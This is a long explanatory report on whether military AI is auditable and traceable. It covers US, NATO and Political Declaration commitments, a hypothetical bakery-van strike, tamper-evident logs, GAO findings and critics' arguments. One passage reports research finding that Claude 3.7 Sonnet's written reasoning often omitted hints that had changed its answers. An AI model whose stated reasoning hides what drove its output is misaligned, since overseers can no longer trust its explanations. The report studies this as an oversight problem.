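# Auditability and Traceability Gaps in Military AI Systems

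## What a military AI audit needs and what governments have promised

Governments have promised to make military artificial intelligence (AI) auditable and traceable. These properties matter most after something has gone wrong. When a strike kills the wrong people, investigators have to find out what the software did, why it did it, and who is responsible for the result. Armed forces use AI to sort drone footage, merge intelligence reports and propose targets, often through decision-support systems, which analyse information and propose options to a person who decides. That person may have seen only a box on a screen, which appeared because of data and design choices that other people made, perhaps years earlier.

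Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the data, design choices, software version and people that produced it. A system is auditable if its records are complete and accessible enough for a reviewer to check it against a standard. An engineer at the manufacturer may be able to trace every output of a targeting program while nobody else can audit it, because the records are on the manufacturer's servers or because no one wrote down how accurate the program had to be. The armed forces' own authorised personnel conduct internal audits, while external audits are conducted by outside bodies such as a legislature's watchdog, a court or an international inquiry.

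Explainability is the ability to say why a model gave a particular output, which is different from having a record of that output. Image-recognition models compute their outputs from millions of numerical weights, and often nobody can give a short reason why one photograph scored 0.94 and another 0.31. Investigators can still learn a lot without such a reason if the unit has kept the photograph and the exact version of the model. They can run the model again, confirm the 0.94, and then alter the photograph in small steps to see what changes the score. If the unit has kept no records, they can't identify which output needs explaining.

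### Data, design and decisions

The most detailed official account of the records involved is the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a 2019 white paper from a committee that advises the US secretary of defense. The Board treated explainability separately from traceability, as one possible way to check that a model is reliable, and thought the amount of explainability needed should depend on whether lives were at stake. Its suggestions for traceability concern documentation and fall into three groups.

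Records about data cover its provenance (where it came from, when it was collected and how it changed afterwards) and the labels people attached to it. The Defense Innovation Board recommended "datasheets", standard forms on which the makers of a dataset record their assumptions, the population they sampled, the collection period, how they cleaned and labelled the data, and a suggested date for retiring it. Data goes out of date as vehicles, uniforms and the use of buildings change.

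Design records cover the model's version, tests and intended use. The Board wanted developers to hand over their design documents and state their assumptions about the sensors and the system's operating environment.

The third group concerns decisions. A decision log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, what it recommended, what the operator saw and what the operator did. The Board went only part of the way, proposing logs of who had access to a system and with what authority, records of what they used it for, and after-action reviews. Its discussion of traceability does not cover what appeared on the operator's screen. The Board noted that reviews after a deployment depend on stored data, and that a small device at the front has little weight or power to spare for storage. It also noted that nobody can trace all the data behind a system that keeps learning in the field. As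 a partial substitute, it suggested putting hypothetical cases to such a system at intervals and keeping the answers as a history of its behaviour.

### An invented strike

In a hypothetical case, an army uses a detector, a program that finds military vehicles in drone photographs. Its measured precision is 92%, meaning that 92 of every 100 vehicles it flagged in testing were military. In one week it proposes 200 targets. The expected number of wrong proposals is 200 × 0.08 = 16, and if the errors are independent, the actual number will usually fall between about 8 and 24. An operator approves proposal 137, and a missile destroys a bakery van.

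Everyone involved knew that some proposals would be wrong, so the figure of 16 doesn't establish anything about this one. The investigator starts with the decision log. At 14:06 the detector, running version 3.2 of its model, gave the van a score of 0.94. The screen showed a cropped still photo with a red box around the van and the word "military", but not the score. The operator approved after nine seconds without opening the live video. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to verify that a target is military, and the log is the only record that bears directly on how this operator went about it. An inquiry that stopped here would probably blame the operator.

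But the log entry also gives the version number, which leads to a test report. The manufacturer had tested version 3.2 on photographs of 1,000 vehicles in open desert, half of them military. The detector correctly flagged 460 of the 500 military vehicles and wrongly flagged 40 of the 500 civilian ones, so 92% of its 500 alerts were right. The stated intended use was desert terrain, but the strike took place in a town.

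Precision depends on the mix of vehicles in view, so it can fall sharply in a town even if the detector recognises each vehicle as well there as in a desert. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 vehicles in the town are military. The detector still flags 92% of those, or 46, and 8% of the 950 civilian vehicles, or 76. Only 46 of the 122 alerts are right, a precision of about 38%, so the army should expect about 125 of 200 proposals to be wrong. The design record therefore shifts the inquiry to whoever cleared a desert detector for use in a town and whoever gave the operator the 92% figure without the conditions under which it held.

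The investigator still has to explain why the detector mistook a bakery van for a military one. The training photographs were taken at a desert firing range six years before the strike. Contractors had been instructed to label every vehicle with a box-shaped rear as military, because every such vehicle on that range was. The detector may have learned the same rule, and the investigator can test this without interpreting the model's weights, by running version 3.2 on photographs of other vans.

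The records also have to refer to one another. Without the version number in the log, the investigator could not have told which test report applied, and if that report had not identified the dataset, the investigator could not have traced the system back any further than its manufacturer.

### Tamper-evident logs

An investigator needs some reason to trust the log, because the people who keep it may be under investigation. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data into a short string of characters and gives an entirely different string if even one character of the input changes. The software hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash. If *e*ₙ is entry number *n* and *H* is the hash function, then *h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), so each hash depends on all the earlier entries.

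Suppose an officer in the invented case later changes the operator's nine seconds to ninety. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the hash of entry 137 no longer matches the stored one. But an officer who controls the whole log could hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes as well. The usual defence is for the unit to regularly deposit its latest hash with someone outside its control, such as an inspector general or a court, because a rewritten chain will not end in the deposited hash. The recipient cannot read the log entries from the hash, so they learn nothing about the operation from it.

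The method exposes later changes to the log. It cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything it should have. It also does not give anyone permission to open the log, and the official texts differ on access in small but important ways.

### The American principle of 2020

The Defense Innovation Board proposed that the Pentagon's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It chose "traceable" to match principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had issued in May 2019 with American approval. Under the board's draft, the department's "AI engineering discipline" should be advanced enough for "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure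 and documentation".

The Pentagon adopted the five principles on 21 February 2020, and *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Department of Defense, 2020) gives the adopted wording. The list of auditable things stayed almost the same. The promise became firmer because "should" became "will", and the duty moved from the engineering discipline in general to the department's actual AI capabilities, in deployment as well as development. The "technical experts" became "relevant personnel". This phrase is wider, since a commander or a military lawyer may be relevant without being a technical expert, but it is also vaguer, because the principle does not define "relevant". Both versions require auditable methodologies, but neither supplies the standard that an audit would need to check them against.

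Of the three kinds of record, the 2020 principle explicitly covers data and design. For decisions, it requires only that personnel understand "operational methods". Those words could imply a duty to keep decision logs, especially as the principle extends to deployment, but the principle does not state one.

The principle is internal policy, not a statute. The deputy secretary reaffirmed it in a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders, who were to carry it out through a working council and a programme called Responsible AI (Department of Defense, 2021). The department's leaders can revise the principle on their own authority, and its wording gives no one outside the department a right to see records.

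### NATO's principles of 2021

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles as part of its first AI strategy, including one called "Explainability and Traceability". Under this principle, AI applications are to be appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through "the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures". The principle also covers verification, assessment and validation "at either a NATO and/or national level".

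The sequence of methodologies, sources and procedures seems to derive from the American list, and the allies said they had drawn on one another's approaches. If so, NATO shortened "data sources" to "sources" and "design procedures" to "procedures", and dropped the word "auditable" entirely. The only audits in the 2021 strategy are "security audits", which stress-test AI against hostile interference. The strategy also names no reviewer, although its reference to NATO or national mechanisms points to official bodies and leaves each ally free to rely on its own.

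NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024. The revision lists the six principles by name without rewording them. The new material describes a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes, and the beginnings of an alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI through a network of affiliated test centres. The revision does not mention audit. Such tests can produce good design records before a system enters service, but reconstructing a particular strike afterwards is a different task.

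The allies "commit" to the principles, which therefore carry political weight, but the strategy is not a treaty. According to NATO, the principles serve as a baseline for members, some of which already had their own, and do not affect or supersede existing national or international obligations.

### The Political Declaration, February and November 2023

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, the US State Department presented twelve guidelines for other governments to endorse. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced them all. One was that states should develop military AI "with auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures, and documentation". That sentence doesn't name an auditor, who could as easily be a parliament or an international body as the armed forces themselves.

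The version that governments endorsed, the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, dates from November 2023 and closes that gap. Paragraph F lists the same four things as the February guideline and asks that they be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The word "their" refers to the endorsing states, so each state's own defence staff do the auditing. Within days, two Pentagon officials confirmed this. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, wrote that paragraph F was not intended to suggest or require that people outside a state's defence establishment be able to audit these things. Shawn Steene had helped develop the declaration, so this is strong evidence of what the drafters intended.

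Publication changed too. In February states were to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI. In November the duty was to adopt and implement them. Endorsing states do still undertake to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and each state decides what is appropriate. (The November text also dropped a guideline on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.)

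Paragraph F concerns how states develop AI, a reading shared by Steene and Jenks in their commentary, so it does not cover decision logs. Other paragraphs deal with use, through training, legal reviews and the monitoring of systems that keep learning, but none of them calls for a record of individual decisions. The declaration does, however, cover much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems and even payroll software, so the declaration would apply to the detector in the invented case.

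The declaration is deliberately not legally binding, and it does not change or add to endorsing states' obligations under international law. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, places it within a longer American effort to win non-binding understandings on military AI while opposing the binding agreement on autonomous weapons that many other states wanted.

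Support grew quickly at first, from 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023 to 54 by March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use* (2024) reports that the endorsing states held their first full meeting that month and planned three working groups. The latest figure is from October 2024, when DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had put the number at close to 60.

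### The American position since 2025

The United States, which launched the declaration, has since lost interest in it. The meetings and working groups stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That October the United States voted against a United Nations resolution on military AI, saying it risked leading to "a global governance regime", though it had supported the resolution's predecessor. The General Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. In February 2026 the United States declined to endorse the outcome of the third summit in the series that began in The Hague, after endorsing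 the first two, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, lists 45 endorsing states.

Successive US administrations, by contrast, have opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the United States still preferred voluntary guidelines and wanted five years to develop them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026).

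The vocabulary of US policy has changed. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that, according to Just Security, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and limits the use of AI to "any lawful use". In June the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president's policy for AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It contains neither "traceable" nor "auditable". The president instead asked for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Such monitoring could generate decision records, but the memorandum does not require anyone to keep them.

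Under the memorandum's "Accountability" section, commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level of command. That responsibility is for the obligations listed just before the section, which concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. Those obligations do not cover mistaken strikes abroad. The memorandum does not mention the 2020 principles, so it does not explicitly repeal them. But the president ordered the secretary of war and the other agency heads to bring all their relevant policies into line with the new policy and to review them again every year.

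## The case for audit within the armed forces, and how far it has been carried out

The main reason for keeping audits inside the armed forces is secrecy. An enemy who read the full file on the detector in the invented strike would learn that it classifies box-shaped vehicles as military, and could move missile launchers into vehicles of another shape. The training photographs would also show what a drone's camera can make out from a given height, and the decision log would show how quickly operators approve a target. Some of this information stays sensitive for years, so delaying publication would only partly help.

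Reviewers with security clearances can still, in principle, see everything. An inspector general or a military lawyer can read the log alongside the raw training data, rerun the model and question the operator, while a journalist or a foreign court usually has to work from a redacted summary. Defenders of internal audit can therefore argue that it goes deeper than a public audit would. Secrecy also doesn't have to protect the guilty, since courts-martial have rules for hearing classified evidence behind closed doors.

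Adopting AI could also give an army better evidence about its own mistakes. When staff officers plan a strike on paper and over the radio, investigators later depend on hurried notes and memory. A targeting program can write a complete decision log with no extra work for the operator.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which issued its final report in 2021, took this idea furthest, arguing that audit trails should allow a tribunal to re-create events. To re-create the bakery-van strike rather than just summarise it, the army would have to keep the drone video, version 3.2 of the model, its settings and the program that drew the red box. If the system included a language model that picks its words partly at random, the army would have to keep the random numbers too.

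The commission admitted that this costs money. Suppose an army keeps 20 drones in the air around the clock, each sending video at 5 megabits a second. Each drone would produce 2.25 gigabytes an hour, and all 20 would produce about 400 terabytes a year. A rich army can afford the disks, but it will probably spend more on moving the video from the front to a secure archive, keeping old models working, and paying people who know how to use them.

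The last part of the official case concerns trust. The Pentagon's view is that responsible practice overcomes users' hesitancy and so speeds adoption, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. An operator who knows that the detector was right 92% of the time in the desert and 38% in the town can rely on it in the desert and double-check it in the town. Without those figures, the operator has to guess and may refuse to use the detector.

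### From principles to paperwork

Principles alone do not specify what a programme manager should record. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the five American principles are not enough to guide work from development through purchasing to operations. The deputy secretary's memorandum of May 2021 began to fill this gap with six "tenets": governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a wider community of partners, and the workforce.

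Requirements validation matters most for audit. A requirement states what a system must do, and the armed forces write it before they buy the system. If the army in the invented case had required 90% precision in towns, a reviewer could have compared the test report with that figure and found that nobody had tested for it. Requirements could supply the standard that the 2020 principle lacks.

In 2022 the Pentagon turned the tenets into a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, with 64 lines of effort. The plan directed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to write policy and guidance, but left most of the work to the Pentagon's "components" (the armed services, agencies and commands), which had to find their own staff and resources. According to GAO, one of the first efforts the components completed was appointing people to lead the other efforts.

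In March 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, began trying out the principles on its own AI prototypes. This work led to a set of worksheets, published in November 2021. The unit's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* says that vendors and programme managers must answer the worksheets' questions at the planning, development and deployment stages. The CDAO later expanded the guidelines into a toolkit, according to the Mack Institute at the Wharton School. Projects use the toolkit voluntarily. Its assessment has one stage called "Log for Traceability" and another that covers continuous monitoring. The CDAO (2024) also listed free testing software and guidance on generative AI among its products.

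Worksheets have the advantage that a manager records the intended use, such as "desert", at the planning stage, years before anyone has a reason to distort the answer. But the people who fill in the worksheets also build and buy the system, so someone else still has to check what they wrote.

### Weapons rules and NATO's review board

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has more authority than a toolkit because it binds the whole Department of Defense. The January 2023 version requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, in proportion to the harm an unintended attack could do. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, so they can refuse a poorly documented system at either stage.

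The directive covers weapons, but it is less clear how it applies to a separate program that only proposes targets to a headquarters. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what the core term "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for an update. Like the 2020 principle, the directive leaves open who counts as "relevant".

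NATO's counterpart is the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which allied defence ministers set up in October 2022 with members from the national governments. Its first task was to write a certification standard, a common set of checks that projects could use to show they follow the alliance's principles. Such a standard would help auditors compare systems from several countries. But the board's job is to advise and set standards, and the allies remain responsible for investigating particular strikes.

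### The case for speed

The current American leadership is more worried about moving too slowly. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, as saying that speed "defines victory in the AI era". Commercial models improve within months, so a force that spends a year approving one will fight with an old model against an enemy with a newer one. Hegseth concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means roughly how well a model does what people want.

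The argument for speed is about safety as well as power. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as counting slow testing, contracting and data sharing among "operational risks", because soldiers may die while a tool they need awaits approval. In the June memorandum NSPM-11, the White House adds that rivals field their own systems with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. If AI does reduce that harm, delay also leads to civilian deaths, though nobody investigates the strikes that a better tool would have prevented.

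Hegseth also wants to make AI systems reliable by having units try them in the field, report back within days and receive corrected versions quickly. That might have worked in the invented case. About 31 of the detector's first 50 alerts in the town would have been wrong, when the desert test had led the army to expect 4. A unit that counted the false alerts would have noticed the problem on the first day. But it would have had to record each alert and find out what the vehicle really was, so learning this quickly needs decision logs at least as much as a slow inquiry does.

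The January strategy includes ways to put this argument into practice. A "Barrier Removal Board" under Michael's office meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification. The CDAO must arrange with vendors to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and the armed forces must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing what to buy.

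### What the 2026 documents change

The strategy adds some record-keeping duties, and neither it nor NSPM-11 contains a general order to stop keeping records. Components must maintain catalogues of their data and deliver them to the CDAO. Programme managers must document the interfaces of their AI systems well enough for another company to connect to them without the main contractor's help. The CDAO must measure how much people use each system and what it does for the mission. Hegseth wants these records so that the department can exploit its data and swap out parts, but an investigator could also use the data catalogues to find where a dataset came from.

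The waiver board, however, could on a plain reading waive the audit duties in any of the 2020 principles, the pathway and Directive 3000.09, because all three are internal policy. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or file them with the system concerned. An investigator who finds no test report for a detector would then be unable to tell whether someone had lost the report, skipped the test without permission or received a waiver to skip it.

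Thirty-day adoption leaves little time to test a general-purpose model for military work, and each new model needs its own test report because a report on version 3.2 proves little about version 4.0. If a model runs on a vendor's servers and the vendor retires it, investigators can read its past outputs but can't run it again, so they can't re-create events as the commission suggested. The strategy does not require anyone to preserve models that newer ones have replaced.

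Hegseth also gave the CDAO authority to release the department's data to any cleared user with a valid purpose. A critic named Dalton, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, asks who would answer for a misused model trained on intelligence data: the agency that collected the data, the CDAO that released it, or the contractor that used it. Good provenance records would show who did what, but not which of the three had the duty to prevent the misuse.

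NSPM-11 removed a layer of rules by replacing National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first. Biden's policy had come with a framework under which agencies assessed the risks of high-impact AI and listed such uses every year. Those assessments and lists were the sort of design record an auditor would ask for first.

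The new memorandum also orders replacements. By 3 September 2026, officials were to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and to keep it as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies. By 3 October, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. How much documentation is still required depends on these texts and on a classified annex. The secretary also had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, so its 2023 audit clause may change.

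One provision of NSPM-11 helps traceability. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House presents this as protection against vendors who might switch off or weaken a system. It also makes decision logs more useful as evidence, because a logged version number doesn't reliably identify the model used if the vendor can change that model without telling the government.

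The 2020 principles still formally stand, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the programme that implements them. Hegseth's strategy, however, explains "Responsible AI" only by demanding that models be free of "ideological 'tuning'" and of vendors' restrictions on lawful military use. It also instructs the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line. An officer can still cite the principles when asking a contractor for documentation, but the contractor can ask the board for a waiver.

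### What the Government Accountability Office found

GAO's report of 14 October 2026, which a Senate committee requested, is the best public evidence of how far the Pentagon had put its own rules into practice. GAO surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, and the Special Operations and Cyber Commands. Each answered for a single AI project, such as automatic target recognition. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

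GAO warned against generalising from the ten projects, which are less than 3% of the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. The true total is probably higher, because an earlier GAO review found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. The answers also came from people who worked on the projects and had some reason to present them well.

| Question or measure | Result |
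|---|---|
| Steps to set up oversight bodies in guidance | 9 of 10 components |
| Steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 of 10 components |
| No requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 of 10 projects |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 yes, 3 "don't know" |
| Operational risks identified | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Unfinished lines of effort, April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
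| Filled posts in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

These results partly support the official case. Every component had taken at least one step on governance, so the programme had gone beyond memoranda from Washington. GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage, so a project without matching requirements in 2025 may have acquired them since.

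But internal audit needs records, a standard, and reviewers who can get at both, and the survey turned up problems with each. Where no requirement matches the tenets, a reviewer has nothing of that kind to check the system against. Where nobody knows whether monitoring will continue after deployment, the records of performance in the field may never exist. (Monitoring is also less than a decision log, and the published results do not show how many of the ten projects keep one.)

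Two written answers weaken the argument more than the totals do. The Air Force told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A security clearance gives reviewers access to the government's files but not a company's, so the claim that cleared reviewers can see everything holds only if the contract gives them access. The Marine Corps answered that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where secrecy makes internal audit the only option.

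Timing is a weaker excuse for the shortage of people. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that supports the whole programme, including one for an AI ethicist, but it had filled three by February 2026. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components share their experience, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and struggled to learn how other components had done it.

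The findings do not fit the case for speed well either. Hegseth's strategy did not cause these failures, because the council had stopped meeting before the present administration took office and the survey ended five months before he signed the strategy. But a division with three staff, a council that did not meet and a half-finished plan seem unlikely to have slowed 378 projects much. Hegseth's other complaints, about contracting and software approvals, may well be justified. GAO did not compare how long projects took with and without documentation duties, so its report cannot show whether those duties slow deployment or, as promised in the 2022 pathway, speed it up.

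Czyz also pointed out that the tenets are legally weak because they rest on a memorandum. "It's not a department instruction", she told NPR. GAO recommended that the CDAO address the staff shortage and give the council a charter that sets its members' duties and how often it meets. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations in an email but had acted on neither by 22 October, and it did not answer when NPR asked for a date.

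Until August 2025 the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the board that can waive its rules. CDAO officials told GAO that the office is unlikely to fill the seven empty posts while the reorganisation continues.

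## The critics' case that these promises do not secure accountability

The Pentagon would satisfy GAO by filling its seven empty posts and finishing its plan, but it would not satisfy the scholars and campaigners who object to the promises themselves. Some doubt that any record can show why a neural network made a mistake or who should answer for it. Others object that nobody outside the armed forces has a right to see the records, or a way to punish an army that keeps none.

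### Records of an opaque model

Arthur Holland Michel, who researched military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes predictability from understandability in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). Predictability is how far people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability is how far they can grasp why it does it. A neural network may pass every test without anyone knowing why, and may then fail when conditions change. Understandability also depends on the person, so a system that makes sense to its designer may baffle an operator who has only seconds to decide.

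A complete log doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose the investigator of the bakery-van strike blanks out the van's rear in the photograph, and the score falls from 0.94 to 0.40. The rear evidently mattered, but the detector might have learned to react to box shapes, double doors or the shadow below a tailgate, and each rule would lead to different mistakes on other images. More experiments can rule out some of these explanations, but they can't prove that the investigator has thought of every possible one.

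Explanation software offers a quick way to interpret a model's output, but its explanations are sometimes misleading. A saliency map, for example, colours the pixels that supposedly influenced a score most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Some maps changed, but others, including those from a popular method called guided backpropagation, stayed almost the same, so they must have been showing mostly the edges in the picture.

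Language models' written explanations can be just as misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

In a second report, *Known Unknowns* (2021), Holland Michel wrote that battlefield data may be incomplete, poor or deliberately falsified by the enemy, and may differ from the training data in ways nobody foresaw. An army can be sure that such problems will cause some failures, but it cannot predict when or how. Provenance records would not show which of the many patterns in the desert photographs the detector had learned.

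The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks critics ask too much of explanations. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), he argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI and that most of the rest use models simple enough to explain. When a system is opaque, he argues, explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters. Soldiers need to learn how the system behaves in practice and how to work with it, and a neat explanation may even lead them to trust it too much. On this view, tested reliability matters more to the user than a reason for each output. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of armed conflict, wants states to test autonomous weapons in realistic and variable environments, and calls adequate predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

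Wood is persuasive about the operator, who would have learned more from the 38% precision figure for the town than from any coloured map. But an investigator does a troubleshooter's job, and Wood says troubleshooters are the people who benefit from explanations. Still, opacity is probably a greater obstacle to repairing a system than to assigning blame. A court judging whether the army took proper precautions would ask what the army had tested and what it told the operator, and ordinary records can show both even if nobody ever learns why the van scored 0.94.

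### Secrecy around the model

That answer depends on a court seeing the records. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, doubts that outsiders can check an opaque model inside a secret institution, a combination she calls *The Double Black Box* (2025). Citizens can't watch secret agencies directly, so they rely on overseers such as legislative committees, judges and inspectors general. These overseers work largely by asking officials for reasons, but even an honest official who acted on an opaque model's output may be unable to explain the decision fully.

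American courts often dismiss challenges to military action before examining the evidence. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the government had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it would have required judges to second-guess the president's choice of a military target. Even a perfect log of the decision would not have changed that result. Congress has wider powers, since it can demand documents and withhold money. But its members can't ask about a system unless they know it exists, and few of them have staff with both the security clearance and the skills to test a model.

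Defenders of classified oversight can point to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges hear secret requests for surveillance. In 2011 one of them, John Bates, found that the National Security Agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and that its rules for handling them violated the Constitution. The agency changed the rules, so cleared outsiders can evidently understand complicated secret technology well enough to correct it.

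But Bates learned of the problem from the government, and he complained that this was the third time in under three years that officials had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The public did not learn of his ruling until 2013. The case suggests that cleared reviewers can be effective when they have real power over a programme, and that they would be more effective if they could inspect the system without waiting for officials to admit a problem. For commercial models, they would also need access to the vendor's files, which the Air Force told GAO it lacked.

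### Many contributors and no culprit

Even perfect records might show only small, ordinary failures. If an outside court did get the whole bakery-van file, it would find contractors who followed instructions, a tester who reported honestly, an officer who cleared the detector for the town and an operator who trusted it.

Dustin Lewis, Gabriella Blum and Naz Modirzadeh of Harvard Law School examined this difficulty in *War-Algorithm Accountability* (2016). They define a "war algorithm" as any algorithm that is expressed in computer code, put into effect through a constructed system and capable of operating in relation to armed conflict, which is broad enough to include a detector that only proposes targets. They understand accountability as a duty to account for the exercise of power, and look for it in state responsibility, individual criminal liability and "scrutiny governance", which includes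 outside monitoring and codes of conduct. Criminal law is hard to apply because a prosecutor has to show what a particular person knew and intended, while many people work on the code, some of them years before the war.

Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examine accountability for autonomous weapons in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). Investigators must first tell a violation from a lawful accident, then link it to a person or a state. Both tasks are hard while governments disagree about what a commander must know about a system before using it. The researchers see traceability as part of the answer, but say it must be combined with clear standards of conduct for the people involved.

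Even before AI, detailed evidence about an attack did not always lead to prosecution. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's investigators gathered a great deal of evidence about who did what, and found a chain of human mistakes made worse by failures of equipment and procedure. Commanders disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none. The military concluded that the attack was not a war crime because, in its view, a war crime requires intent, and nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

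Command responsibility, usually cited to show that the law doesn't need to find one person who caused the error, applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Under this doctrine, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If everyone in the chain made an innocent mistake, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Armies can still discipline a commander for negligence, as they did after Kunduz, but they do so under their own rules and usually in private.

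State responsibility is the better reply. International law attributes soldiers' conduct to their state, so an injured state need not find out which officer was careless. After the United States, relying on bad maps and databases, bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. It described the payment for the casualties as voluntary and admitted no legal liability. A claimant who wants more than a voluntary payment must still prove a breach, such as a failure to do everything feasible to verify the target. The attacking state holds the records needed to prove this and may not have accepted the jurisdiction of any court that could hear the claim.

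### Promises without penalties

The 2020 principles, the NATO strategy and the Political Declaration set no penalty for an army that keeps no records. European law shows what a harder rule looks like. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk civilian systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, the logs must include the images that produced a match and the names of the people who verified it. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. (The high-risk rules take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.)

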